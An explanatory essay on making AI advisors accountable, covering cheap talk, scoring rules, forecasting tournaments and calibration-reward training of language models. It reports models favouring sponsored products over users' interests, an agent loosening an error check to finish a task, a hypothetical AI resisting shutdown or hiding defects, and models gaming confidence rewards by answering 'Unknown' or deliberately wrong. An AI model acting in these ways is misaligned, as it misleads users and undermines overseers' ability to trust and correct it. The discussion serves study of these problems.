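# Making AI advisors accountable for the quality of their advice

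## What accountability does for advice, and who can bear it when the advisor is an AI

People who give advice for a living usually have a stake in it, meaning something to gain or lose depending on how good the advice is. A forecaster's pay may depend on accuracy, an analyst's past calls are on record, a doctor can lose a licence, and a client who suffers from careless advice can sue. Accountability is the general name for such arrangements. AI systems now do much of the same work. *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites research finding that nearly half of interactions with AI assistants seek information or practical guidance. But an AI model draws no pay, holds no licence and owns nothing that a court could take. Whether anything can replace the missing stake, and who would have to hold it, depends on what the stake did for the person seeking advice.

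A homeowner with an ageing roof has to decide how much to spend on it before winter, but she cannot tell rot from weathering. She asks an inspector who can, decides what to spend after hearing his report, and learns over the winter whether the roof holds. In economics, the homeowner is the principal, who makes the decision and lives with the result, and the inspector is the advisor. She needs him because he knows more than she does, which is also why she cannot easily check what he tells her.

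### Why unbacked advice fails

Suppose the inspector gets some work from local roofers and would like her to spend a little more than the roof needs. He can report any figure without penalty, and she cannot verify it when she hears it. Game theorists call such communication cheap talk, and *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) works out how much it can convey. If she believed every figure he gave, he would add his margin to each one. She would learn to subtract it, he would add more, and no exact figure would stay believable. He can still divide the range of possible figures into intervals and credibly tell her only which interval the true figure lies in.

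In *Lecture 4*, a set of MIT course notes, Wolitzky (2024) works through a version simple enough to restate in dollars. In this restatement, the right amount to spend is equally likely to fall anywhere between $0 and $20,000. Each party's loss grows with the square of the distance from the amount that party prefers, and the inspector always prefers $1,000 more than the homeowner does. Each interval must then be longer than the one below it by four times the bias, or $4,000. Three intervals fit: $0 to about $2,667, from there to about $9,333, and everything above. The inspector can credibly tell her that the roof needs a little, a fair amount or a lot, and "a lot" covers a range of more than $10,000. With a bias of $5,000 or more, not even two intervals fit, and she may as well ignore him.

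In this version the vagueness hurts the inspector too, because he would also prefer her to know more. He would gain from a way to make himself believable, which gives honest advisors a reason to welcome accountability. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* places cheap talk at one end of a continuum, where advisors lose nothing by lying. At the other end, advisors can withhold facts but cannot lie about them. A licence that the inspector could lose puts him somewhere in between.

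An inspector with no ties to any roofer can still fail the homeowner by not climbing up to look at the roof. A proper inspection takes him a morning, she can't see whether he did one, and if he guesses wrong, she is left with the leak. Economists call this moral hazard: the temptation to take too little care when someone else bears the consequences and cannot see the effort.

*Buying Opinions* (Whitmeyer and Zhang, 2022) treats honesty and effort together. The advisor secretly decides how much to learn, learning is costly to him, and nobody can verify the findings he reports. The principal can still get him to do whatever learning she wants and report it honestly, if the truth comes out later and the contract can tie his pay to both the report and the truth. For the roof, his fee would be higher if the winter bears out his report and lower if it does not. If the advisor does not mind risk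 and the contract can include large enough penalties, this costs her no more than if she could watch him work. If his pay can never drop below zero, she may have to overpay, especially for a thorough inquiry. Whitmeyer and Zhang consider the situation hopeless if he is her only source of information about the roof. An AI model is an extreme case of an advisor who cannot pay a penalty, because it cannot collect a fee either.

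### Four jobs that accountability can do

A stake can help the homeowner in four ways. It can reward the inspector for reporting what he believes, reward him for investigating, help her choose a better inspector, and pay for the damage when the advice is bad. A mechanism may do only one of these.

Even contracts that economists design carefully can encourage honesty without encouraging enough effort. Chen and Yu (2021) point out in *Optimal Scoring Rule Design* that a payment formula can give forecasters a reason to report their true beliefs but pay them too little extra to make becoming better informed worthwhile. An inspector paid this way would look at the homeowner's roof only from the pavement, then tell her honestly what he thought of it.

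Choosing a better advisor is different from making a given advisor try harder. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) restates the standard distinction between moral hazard, which concerns hidden action during a relationship, and adverse selection, which concerns what kind of agent one is dealing with before the relationship starts. Some inspectors would miss the rot however much they stood to lose, and a public record of past inspections helps the homeowner avoid them, but it doesn't compensate the customers whose leaks make up the record. An insurance fund that repairs every missed leak and charges all inspectors the same premium does compensate the homeowner, but it gives inspectors no reason to be more careful. A fine payable to the state gives them that reason but doesn't pay for her repair.

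### Where a stake can attach

Now suppose she photographs the roof and asks a chatbot. Training could give the model itself a stake in its answer. The provider, the company that developed the model, could also have a stake, as could a deployer, such as a home-repair website that offers the model under its own name. If the inspector consults the chatbot and passes on its answer, the stake could fall on him or her as a professional.

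Only training changes the model itself. Developers can reward accurate and candid answers during training, for instance with the formulas that grade human forecasters, and this shapes what the model later tells the homeowner. Those rewards have ended by the time she asks, and promising new ones in the conversation seems to achieve little. *I'll pay you or I'll kill you* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025) tested five models from 2024 and 2025 on hard science and engineering questions, with and without an added line that offered a tip (up to a trillion dollars) or made a threat. Tips and threats had no meaningful overall effect on accuracy. Some models did worse when shown an email threatening shutdown, because they responded to the email instead of answering the question. However, the models had no reason to believe these offers, and they may not have known the answers to such hard questions,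 in which case no incentive would have helped.

A language model's effort is largely the computing it uses. Longer reasoning often gives a better answer but costs more, and because a company pays for it, the company rather than the model is tempted to skimp. *Did You Get the Reasoning You Paid For?* (Zhang, Zhang and Liu, 2026) presents a test for such skimping by relays, firms that pass customers' requests on to other companies' models. Customers can pay a relay for a higher reasoning setting but cannot see whether it applies that setting. The test sends the same problem twice, once at the paid setting and once at a lower one, in random order. If the relay has secretly downgraded the paid request, either answer is equally likely to be better, so the paid request will consistently get better answers only if the relay is applying the paid setting.

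Six of the seven commercial relays failed this test on at least one model. A failure is weaker evidence than it sounds, because Zhang and colleagues could certify only 20 of the 27 models they evaluated the method on. Some relays also erred in the other direction and ran more reasoning than the customer had ordered, which earns the relay more money when it bills by usage.

A commercial interest can also bias an AI's advice, much as ties to the roofers can bias the inspector's. Wu and colleagues set up 23 models as booking assistants for a travel company and suggested, but did not require, that they favour certain airlines. Given a choice between a cheaper flight and a sponsored one at nearly twice the price, 18 of the models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83% of trials and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28%, so a model's training matters even when the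 deployer's instruction is the same. The interest behind the biased advice was the travel company's, since none of the models stood to earn a commission. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) reports a replication in which a thirty-token request from the user removed the effect in all twelve models tested, except for harmful sponsored products. A user who already suspects a sponsor can easily add such a request.

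Finance went through a similar shift earlier. Automated investment services often charge a fee on assets instead of the sales commissions that distort human advice. Yet Feng, Li and Liu (2025), in *Robo-Advisors Beyond Automation*, find that the services' portfolios often favour funds issued by the institution that runs the service. Automation removed the salesman's commission but not the firm's own interest. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) accordingly proposes a duty of loyalty for the developer, which controls the model's training and memory and has a commercial interest in keeping users engaged.

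A professional who relays an AI's advice still faces the usual human consequences if it is bad. The homeowner can hold the inspector to his report whatever he used to write it, but she cannot see how he used the AI. *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (2026) studies this problem. In its model, an agent privately chooses the AI model and the number of tokens (the units of text by which providers meter use) for a task, and the principal looks for the contract that serves her best despite the hidden choice. An inspector on a flat fee has a strong incentive to choose a cheap model and a short answer.

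### The accountability asymmetry

*Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (DeBardeleben, 2026) argues that even when all the people around an AI system have something to lose, the component that chooses the action has no future at stake. A scientist tempted to loosen an error check so that a failing simulation will finish knows that the shortcut may end their career, and this can deter them. An AI agent with the same job may take the same shortcut because the job rewards finishing, and afterwards engineers retrain it, restrict its tools or switch it off. DeBardeleben counts these as repairs to an artifact, while the consequences that work as sanctions fall on the people and institutions responsible for the system. Being able to predict harm does not give the AI a stake in it. A chatbot loses nothing when a missed crack costs a homeowner thousands, even if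 it correctly predicted that cost.

This matters less to her than it first appears. Fear of losing a licence was useful only because it made reports honest and careful, and a model trained to be honest and careful would serve her just as well. The difference is more serious in situations that the training didn't cover. When something happens that nobody foresaw, an inspector can still ask himself how his conduct would look at a hearing, but a model's trained habits may not carry over.

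Most deployed AI systems have no lasting interest in their reputation or continued operation, and DeBardeleben doubts that giving them one would make anyone safer. He grants that penalties might deter a system with such a stake, but a system with a strong interest in its own survival might also resist shutdown or conceal its defects to keep its authority. The homeowner would then be relying on an advisor with a motive to hide its earlier mistakes about her roof. Penalties help only if the institution can impose them reliably and without giving the system new reasons to evade control, which DeBardeleben calls a demanding condition.

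One reply is that the law holds the firms that build and operate an autopilot responsible, not the autopilot itself, and that this may be enough. DeBardeleben agrees that liability gives firms a reason to take care, and he does not want to make the model a legal person or shift blame away from the deployer. But he argues that unless the firm turns its liability into controls that operate before the system acts, liability "arrives mainly as a postmortem fact." Yet a manufacturer that expects to pay for crashes tests its autopilots before selling them, so its liability can affect the product in advance. The asymmetry is therefore a weak objection to using AI advisors at all, but it is still a good reason to ask how much the firm's caution affects the particular answer the homeowner reads.

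DeBardeleben's remedy is to separate the process that proposes an action from whatever approves it, though he thinks systems that only read and summarise need lighter controls. When a chatbot advises a homeowner about her roof, she decides whether to follow the recommendation, but she asked because she could not judge the roof herself. Her approval is therefore a poor check unless she can get a second opinion from a source with different information, and a second chatbot with similar training may miss the same problems.

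### Accountability as answerability

Drawing on political theory, Kun (2025) argues in *Can AI be Accountable?* that an agent is accountable to a forum if the forum can demand information about what the agent did, discuss it with the agent and impose a sanction. Kun's model case is Magna Carta, which in 1215 let any four of 25 elected barons bring a complaint to the king and claim redress, backed by the force of all 25. For AI, the forum might be a regulator or a group of outside auditors, and the party responsible for the system would answer to it. Kun's examples of what an AI might have to answer for include ordinary advice, such as telling a user which coffee machine to buy.

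DeBardeleben and Kun agree that people and firms must answer for the advice, but disagree about how correcting the model relates to accountability. DeBardeleben classes correction as engineering feedback, outside accountability proper. Kun treats better future behaviour as the purpose of accountability and sanctions as a means to it. Kun's view suits advice better, because the next person with an old roof needs a correct answer and gains nothing from knowing that somebody was punished for the last wrong one. It also requires that someone be able to find out why the advice was given, which merely having something at stake does not.

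The Houston school district, one of Kun's cases, used proprietary software to score teachers by their students' test results and relied on the scores when deciding dismissals and merit raises. Neither the teachers nor the district could learn how the software arrived at a score. The teachers eventually won in court, and the district stopped using the software about a decade after its introduction.

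Kun rejects the idea that customers are a sufficient forum. Reid Hoffman and Greg Beato argue in their book *Superagency* that developers should be free to release AI products without asking permission and then adjust them in response to what users report. Kun compares this to a king telling his barons to leave England if they think he plunders too much. The homeowner can switch chatbots, but she will have a reason to do so only after the ceiling has collapsed, and only if she works out that the advice was to blame.

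## Paying forecasters for accuracy: proper scoring rules

The most direct way to give an advisor a stake is to make the fee depend on whether the advice turns out right. Economists and statisticians have worked out how to do this for advice given as a probability. Suppose the homeowner asks the inspector how likely her roof is to leak this winter, and he believes the chance is 70%. She will leave the roof alone until spring whatever he answers, so his forecast cannot change the outcome (a later section drops that assumption). In spring she pays him by a formula based on the probability he reported and whether the roof leaked.

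Such a formula is a scoring rule. It is proper if reporting his true belief gives the advisor an expected score at least as good as any other report would, and strictly proper if every other report gives him a worse one. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) traces the idea to Glenn Brier, who in 1950 wanted a score that forecasters could not improve by reporting dishonestly. John McCarthy first stated the general condition clearly in 1956. The same formulas can serve as rewards in training AI systems, the subject of the next section.

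### Why honesty pays under some formulas and not others

An obvious formula, which pays the inspector in proportion to the probability he gave to what actually happened, rewards him for exaggerating his confidence. Suppose $100 is at stake and he believes the chance of a leak is 70%. If he reports 70%, he earns $70 if the roof leaks and $30 if it stays dry, so he expects 0.7 × $70 + 0.3 × $30 = $58. If he claims to be certain of a leak, he gets $100 with probability 0.7 and nothing otherwise, an average of $70. Whenever he thinks a leak is more likely than not, each point he adds to his report raises his expected pay, so he does best by reporting 100%. Neyman (2024), in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, makes the same point with a forecaster choosing among sun, cloud and rain. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, show that the version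 for continuous quantities fails too.

Brier's rule instead charges the forecaster the squared distance between the report and the outcome, counting a leak as 1 and a dry winter as 0. If the inspector believes p and reports r, his expected penalty is

L(r) = p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r²

The derivative of the expected penalty with respect to r is 2(r − p). It is negative when r is below p and positive when r is above it, so the forecaster minimizes his expected penalty by reporting exactly what he believes. The expected penalty also equals p(1 − p) + (r − p)². The first term is uncertainty that no report can remove, and the second is the penalty added by misreporting. With a belief of 70%, he expects a penalty of 0.21 if he reports 70%, 0.25 if he reports 50%, and 0.30 if he reports 100%.

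Under the logarithmic rule, his penalty is minus the natural logarithm of the probability he gave to what happened. His expected penalty is −p ln r − (1 − p) ln(1 − r), and its derivative, (r − p)/(r(1 − r)), again changes sign only at r = p. His expected penalty is 0.61 if he reports his true belief and 0.69 if he reports 50%. If he reports 100%, it is infinite, because he thinks there is a 30% chance that the roof will stay dry, whereas the worst possible penalty under Brier's rule is 1. The public forecasting site Good Judgment Open scores its users with Brier's rule, and Metaculus, a similar site, uses the logarithmic one.

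There are infinitely many other proper rules, and McCarthy and later Leonard Savage worked out what they have in common. Gneiting and Raftery give a rigorous general version. Turn the penalties into rewards, so that higher is better, and let G(p) be the average score of an honest forecaster whose belief is p. Leaving aside some technical conditions, a rule is proper exactly when G is convex, meaning that it never bends downward, and the scores come from its tangent lines. To score a report r, draw the tangent to G at r. Its height at 1 is the score if the roof leaks, and its height at 0 is the score if it doesn't:

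S(r, leak) = G(r) + (1 − r)G′(r)

S(r, dry) = G(r) − rG′(r)

An inspector who believes p and reports r therefore expects G(r) + (p − r)G′(r), which is the height at p of the tangent to G at r. A convex curve never falls below its tangents, so he can expect at most G(p), which he gets by reporting p. The gap between the curve and the tangent at that point is the amount he expects to lose by reporting r instead. For Brier's rule, G(p) is −p(1 − p) and the gap is (r − p)², as before.

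### How curvature pays for a closer look

An inspector can honestly report a guess made from the pavement, so Chen and Yu separate honesty from effort. The curve G shows how much a rule pays him to climb onto the roof. Suppose he would say 50% from the pavement, and a morning on the roof would move him to either 90% or 10%, with equal chances. If he climbs, his expected score is the average of G(90%) and G(10%), which is higher than G(50%) because the curve bends upward. If G were a straight line, he would gain nothing by learning more. For small changes in belief, the gain is roughly half the curvature, G″, times the variance of the change.

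Under Brier's rule, the climb cuts his expected penalty from 0.25 to 0.09. If the homeowner pays him $100 minus $100 times the penalty, his expected fee rises from $75 to $91. An inspector who values his morning at $30 will stay on the pavement and truthfully report 50%.

The homeowner could give the inspector more reason to climb by doubling the fee or by moving the bend in G. Liu and Saona (2026), in *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents*, review earlier work on payments with a fixed floor and ceiling, where the strongest reward for learning comes from a V-shaped G with its point at the advisor's starting belief. For this roof, such a rule pays $100 if the outcome the inspector called more likely happens and nothing otherwise. He expects $50 if he stays on the pavement and $90 if he climbs, so climbing raises his expected pay by $40 instead of $16, with the same $100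 ceiling. But because the sides of the V are straight, he earns the same for saying 60% as for saying 95%, so he has no reason to tell her exactly what he found. *Optimization of Scoring Rules* (2020) finds that standard choices such as the quadratic rule, which does reward exact reports, can be very far from optimal for rewarding effort.

The right curve for a principal depends on how she will use the forecast. If a repair costs $2,000 and would prevent $10,000 of damage, she should repair whenever the chance of a leak is above 20%, and it matters little to her whether the true figure is 60% or 70%. Gneiting and Raftery describe a result in which a rule's curvature at each probability is the weight it gives to decisions with that threshold. Brier's rule has a curvature of 2 everywhere. The logarithmic rule's curvature is 1/(p(1 − p)), which is 4 at 50% and about 101 at 1% or 99%, so it suits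 a principal who needs to tell a small risk from a tiny one. Waghmare and Ziegel point out that two proper rules can also rank the same pair of imperfect forecasters differently, however many forecasts are compared.

Paying forecasters more improves their accuracy only slowly. In a model from Neyman's thesis, an expert must forecast the toss of a biased coin and may first flip it as often as he likes, at a fixed cost per flip. After n flips, one more raises his expected score by an amount proportional to 1/n², and he stops when that gain falls below the cost of a flip. His average error is proportional to 1/√n. When flips are cheap, the error is therefore proportional to the fourth root of the cost of a flip relative to the payments, so halving it requires paying him sixteen times as much.

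### Where the incentive breaks with people

All of this assumes an advisor who cares only about his average score. Liu and Saona give the example of an analyst who thinks a project has a 75% chance of success and is paid 100 minus 100 times the Brier penalty. Reporting 75% pays 93.75 if the project succeeds and 43.75 if it fails, for an average of 81.25. Reporting 50% pays 75 either way, and a sufficiently cautious analyst will choose the guaranteed 75. A principal who knows exactly how cautious the analyst is can adjust the payments to restore honesty. If she doesn't know, she needs a rule that keeps analysts honest at every degree of caution. Liu and Saona prove that, in their model, such a rule can do little more than pay one amount if the outcome the analyst called more likely occurs and a lower amount if it doesn't, so she learns only whether the analyst puts the chance of success above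 or below 50%.

Hossain and Okui (2013), in *The Binarized Scoring Rule*, avoid this problem by rewarding forecasters with a chance of winning a fixed prize. The chance rises with the forecaster's score, and anyone who wants the prize should want the highest chance of winning it, however cautious they are about risk.

*Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2022) tested the method on undergraduates in Pittsburgh, with an $8 prize. Participants learned the probability that a computer had picked a red urn rather than a blue one and then had to report that probability back, which let the experimenters check whether each answer was honest. When the true probability of red is 80%, an honest report wins the prize 84% of the time. Reporting 70% wins it 83% of the time, which lowers expected winnings by eight cents, but it gives a better chance of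 winning if the urn turns out to be blue.

Participants who saw these figures gave more false reports than participants who did not, and their errors tended towards 50%. In the study's working-paper version, *Belief Elicitation* (2020), the error rate with full information was above 40%, and only 15% of participants were truthful throughout. Giving participants a calculator that worked out their overall chance of winning removed the tendency towards 50%, but many reports were still false. Agyeah, Samad and Drujano-Ochoa reanalysed the study's data in a *Replication Report* and confirmed the tendency towards 50%.

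The eight cents follow from the mathematics. Under any smooth rule that pays best for the truth, the expected payment barely changes near the truth. Under Brier's rule, a ten-point misreport lowers it by 0.1², or 1%, of the maximum fee, which is eight cents if the fee is $8 and $80 if it is $8,000, so misreporting matters more when the stakes are larger. Danz and colleagues also cite earlier experiments in which proper rules beat improper ones and any payment for accuracy beat none, so their result is a stronger reason not to show people the payoff table than not to pay them. But Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon compared several such methods online with simply asking people, and *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?*, a research blog's account of the study, reports that the theoretically superior methods did not always produce better data.

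Contests create the opposite temptation, which is to report more extreme probabilities than one believes. Suppose two forecasters both believe 70%, and whoever has the better Brier score takes the whole prize. If both are honest, they tie and each has an even chance. If one reports 80% instead, she wins outright whenever the event happens, which is 70% of the time. Her rival's best reply is to report an even higher number, and once both claim certainty, neither can gain by backing down. *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (2024) credits Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007) with first showing this effect. It finds that the effect can persist in larger competitions, although in some conditions forecasters report close to what they believe. In *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, Witkowski, Freeman and Vaughan (2021) design contests that restore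 the incentive to be honest. One does so by giving the most accurate forecaster the best chance of winning without guaranteeing the prize.

It is harder to correct for a forecaster's outside interest in the forecast. Suppose the inspector with friends among the roofers is on the same $100 fee, and each percentage point he adds to the chance of a leak brings him 50 cents' worth of later work. He then does best to report 95% when he believes 70%, because the exaggeration lowers his expected fee by $6.25 but earns him $12.50. The homeowner would have to raise the fee to $500 to limit the exaggeration to five points. A scoring rule can outweigh a small side payment, but she has to know roughly how large the payment is.

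A forecaster's stake in the event can also distort the report. *Identification of misreported beliefs* (2021) points out that standard scoring rules tacitly assume the forecaster values the reward equally whatever happens. An inspector who has personally guaranteed the roof will be short of money if it leaks, so he may overstate the chance of a leak to earn a larger fee in that case.

### Evidence from weather, politics and tournaments

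Weather forecasters are the usual example of what scoring can achieve. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) cites research from 1984 that found meteorologists well calibrated about rain: when they gave a 70% chance, it rained about 70% of the time. Other studies found that expert bridge players and racetrack bettors were also well calibrated. Mellers and colleagues note that all these people got clear, repeated feedback. The example is therefore weak evidence for paying by score, since weather forecasters find out whether it rained however they are paid. Calibrated forecasts can also be unhelpful. Someone who gives the long-run frequency of rain as the forecast every morning is calibrated but doesn't help anyone tell wet days from dry ones. A good Brier score also requires resolution, which means giving higher probabilities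 to the days that turn out wet than to the days that stay dry.

Political experts did much worse. In a study published in 2005, the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected about 29,000 predictions from 284 specialists, on subjects like the stability of multi-ethnic states and the growth of emerging markets. They were overconfident and had trouble beating even simple statistical models. However, they had almost nothing to gain or lose from being accurate. Tetlock had to promise them anonymity to get their cooperation, and the study had no public winners or losers. In *Forecasting Tournaments*, Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014) present this as an important qualification to the common claim that the study proves experts cannot forecast.

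In 2011, IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, began a tournament among five university-based teams. Mellers and Tetlock's team, the Good Judgment Project, recruited volunteers with at least a bachelor's degree. Over two years, it asked them to minimise their Brier scores on 199 questions, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office by the end of 2011. The team randomly assigned most of its forecasters to work alone or in groups, with or without about 45 minutes of training in probability. After the first year, it put the top 2% into elite teams of "superforecasters".

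The table gives average Brier scores for the second year, grouped by how early or late people made their forecasts while a question was open. The project added up the squared errors for both possible answers, so its scores are double those used above. Someone who answered 50% to every yes-or-no question would score 0.50.

| Group | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
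| Alone, trained | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Team, no training | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Team, trained | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

The project won the tournament. Its best method of combining forecasts beat the simple average of untrained people working alone by 60% and the other teams by 40%. Tetlock and colleagues credit better recruitment and retention with roughly 10% of the advantage over the other programmes' forecasters. Training improved accuracy by about 10%, and working in teams or prediction markets improved it by about 10% over working alone. Statistical methods of combining the forecasts added 35% over a simple average. These figures have different baselines, so they can't be added together. The 35% gain also requires several forecasts, so it isn't available to a homeowner with one inspector. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen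 and colleagues, 2016) found that a training module of less than an hour improved Brier scores by 6 to 11% across four years of tournaments.

The superforecasters' lead reflects both how they were selected and what happened afterwards. They were chosen for their performance in the first year, but in the second they were also grouped together and made an average of 7.8 forecasts per question, against 1.6 for ordinary teams. *Identifying and cultivating superforecasters as a method of improving probabilistic predictions* (Mellers and colleagues, 2015) concludes that such people are "partly discovered and partly created". Their scores did not fall back towards the average in either of two successive years, which counts against luck as the explanation. The later section on track records returns to this question.

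None of these gains came from paying by score, because the volunteers received $150 for the first year and $250 for the second if they answered enough questions, regardless of accuracy. They saw their own Brier scores and a leaderboard of the top 10% in their group, and both may have motivated them. But every group saw both, so the experiment has no unscored group for comparison. Tetlock's earlier study can't serve as that comparison, because its participants, questions and training all differed from the tournament's.

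Scoring did make the other improvements possible. Without it, the project could not have identified its top 2%, learned which training worked or given better forecasters more weight in the average. These uses mainly help find better forecasters, and the tournament provides much stronger evidence for that benefit than for the idea that a fee makes a given forecaster try harder. In *The Ability to Predict the Future Is Just Another Skill*, Inverse asked Tetlock why ordinary volunteers had outdone intelligence analysts. He credited intrinsic motivation, saying the volunteers believed that forecasting was a skill worth cultivating.

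## Training AI systems with scoring rules

Fees don't motivate a model, but scores can still change its behaviour through reinforcement learning. Developers have the model answer the same question several times and score each answer. They then adjust its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its responses, to make the better-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Suppose the question is whether a roof will leak, and the roof did leak. Under Brier's rule, an answer that put the chance at 80% scores better than one that put it at 40%, so the adjustment favours the reasoning that led to 80%. Over thousands of questions, training favours whatever habits score well on average.

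Training ends before the homeowner asks her question. It shapes how the model tends to answer, but the model faces no reward or penalty for the advice it gives her.

Training avoids some of the problems scoring rules cause with people. Cautious analysts hedge and undergraduates misread payoff tables, but training pushes a model directly towards the highest average score. Developers can still distort the incentive by accident. One common training method divides each score by the spread of scores among the model's attempts at the same question. This makes the size of each adjustment depend on which forecasts the model happened to produce as well as on the scoring rule, so Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) leave that step out in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*.

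### Why rewarding only correct answers teaches guessing

The usual reward for training models to reason is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. A model with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 on average if it guesses and 0 if it answers "I don't know", so its best strategy is always to guess, and sounding certain doesn't lower its reward.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that this kind of grading is partly to blame for hallucinations, the confident falsehoods that language models produce. *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a 2025 paper that makes the same argument, gives the example of a leading open-source model that was asked for Kalai's birthday and told to answer only if it knew. The model gave a different wrong date in each of three attempts.

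The argument is that language models make false statements for two reasons. A model first learns to predict the next word in a huge body of text. Birthdays, for example, follow no pattern, so when the text has too little information about someone's birthday, the model cannot tell the true date from plausible false ones and will sometimes give a false one. Later training could teach the model to say when it doesn't know, but most of the benchmarks that companies compete on count only right answers, so a model that always guesses ranks above an equally knowledgeable one that admits ignorance. Benchmark results affect the company's reputation rather than the finished model, and this gives the company a reason to train its next model to guess.

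Kalai and colleagues propose "open-rubric" tests, in which the model receives the scoring rule in advance. A right answer might score 1 point, "I don't know" 0, and a wrong answer −t/(1 − t), where t is a threshold the test-setter chooses. Answering then raises the model's expected score only if its probability of being right is above t. With a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer scores −3, so a model with a 60% chance of being right would average 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points by answering and should say "I don't know".

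No single confidence threshold suits everyone. A homeowner deciding where to put a bucket can use a diagnosis that is 60% likely to be right, while one about to replace the roof needs a more certain diagnosis. If the model outputs a probability with its diagnosis, each homeowner can apply their own threshold.

### Rewarding accuracy and honest confidence together

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, train models to give an answer and a confidence in it. Let c be 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and let q be the stated confidence. The reward is

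R = c − (q − c)²

The first term is the usual reward for being right and the second is the Brier penalty. If the answer has probability p of being correct, the expected penalty is p(1 − p) + (q − p)², as in the previous section. The expected reward is therefore

p − p(1 − p) − (q − p)² = p² − (q − p)²

For any given answer, the model gets its highest average score by stating the true probability, p, that the answer is correct. That score is p², which rises with p, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be correct. Suppose a chatbot gives a 60% chance that a ceiling stain comes from cracked flashing and a 30% chance that it comes from condensation. On average, it scores 0.36 if it names the flashing with 60% confidence, 0.09 if it names condensation with 30% confidence, and 0.20 if it names the flashing with complete confidence.

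Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two-thirds of the examples, so the model often lacked information it needed. In a second experiment, they trained the model on 15,000 maths problems. They tested each version on similar questions and on unfamiliar datasets, including ones on trivia, common sense and graduate-level science.

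The table gives accuracy and calibration error. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and the share of answers that were right, with answers sorted into ten bands by confidence. An error of 0.37 means confidence was off by 37 percentage points on average.

| Training data | Reward | Accuracy, familiar | Error, familiar | Accuracy, unfamiliar | Error, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
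| HotpotQA | None (original model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| HotpotQA | Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| HotpotQA | Correctness and Brier | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |
| Maths | None (original model) | 56.1% | 0.39 | 47.8% | 0.45 |
| Maths | Correctness only | 72.9% | 0.26 | 52.5% | 0.49 |
| Maths | Correctness and Brier | 72.7% | 0.10 | 50.9% | 0.25 |

On familiar questions, the combined reward lowered accuracy by about a percentage point or less and removed most of the calibration error. The stated confidence also helped to tell right answers from wrong ones. On the HotpotQA test, a randomly chosen right answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one 69% of the time. After training for correctness alone, the figure was 50%, which is chance.

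Asking a model to take more care reduced calibration error much less than training it on the combined reward. When Damani and colleagues told the model trained only for correctness to analyse its uncertainty before stating a confidence, its calibration error on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained on the combined reward had an error of 0.09 even when they told it to skip that analysis.

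### Confidence reward hacking

The choice of penalty matters more here than it does for a human forecaster, because the model chooses the answer as well as the confidence. Suppose developers keep the reward for correctness but replace the squared penalty with the logarithmic one. An honest answer with a 20% chance of being right then earns, on average,

0.2 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.8 ln 0.8 ≈ −0.30

Suppose a model earns 1 point for a correct answer, minus a logarithmic penalty based on its stated confidence. A deliberately wrong answer given with zero confidence earns 0, which is more than the model can expect from a real attempt until its chance of being right reaches about 65%. If the penalty is instead double the squared error, the deliberately wrong answer is the better choice below 50%. With a Brier penalty and no reward for correctness, a surely wrong answer given with zero confidence scores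 the same as a surely right one given with full confidence, and is much easier to produce.

Tan, Lin and colleagues call this confidence reward hacking in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (July 2026), and their experiments showed that it happens on commonly used datasets. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model with different rewards and sorted most of the test questions by difficulty. On HotpotQA with some paragraphs missing, the model trained for correctness alone answered 63% of the easy questions and 21% of the hard ones correctly. Adding the full logarithmic penalty cut those figures to 20% and 2%, and adding the doubled Brier penalty cut them to 53% and 10%. With Damani's reward, they were 63% and 20%. By the end of training, a model that had learned to game its reward might answer "Unknown" with zero confidence.

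A homeowner might prefer "Unknown" to a bluff, but the model also gave that answer to questions it could have answered correctly. On DeepMath, a set of difficult maths problems, it got between 39% and 53% right when trained for correctness alone and almost none under either faulty reward. That is worse than the theory predicts, since the model must have been able to solve some of those problems reliably. On another maths set, BigMath, the same rewards did little harm. Tan and colleagues do not establish what determines when reward hacking occurs.

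Developers can easily fix these faults once they know about them. Shrinking the logarithmic penalty to under a fifth of its size kept accuracy close to that of training that rewards only correctness. Tan and colleagues also work out which rewards are safe in general. Apart from a possible fixed bonus for being right, a safe reward is equivalent to setting Kalai's graded test at many thresholds at once. Damani's reward gives the lower thresholds more weight. Other weightings produce models that lean slightly towards overconfidence or underconfidence, so a developer who considers one error worse than the other can choose which to risk.

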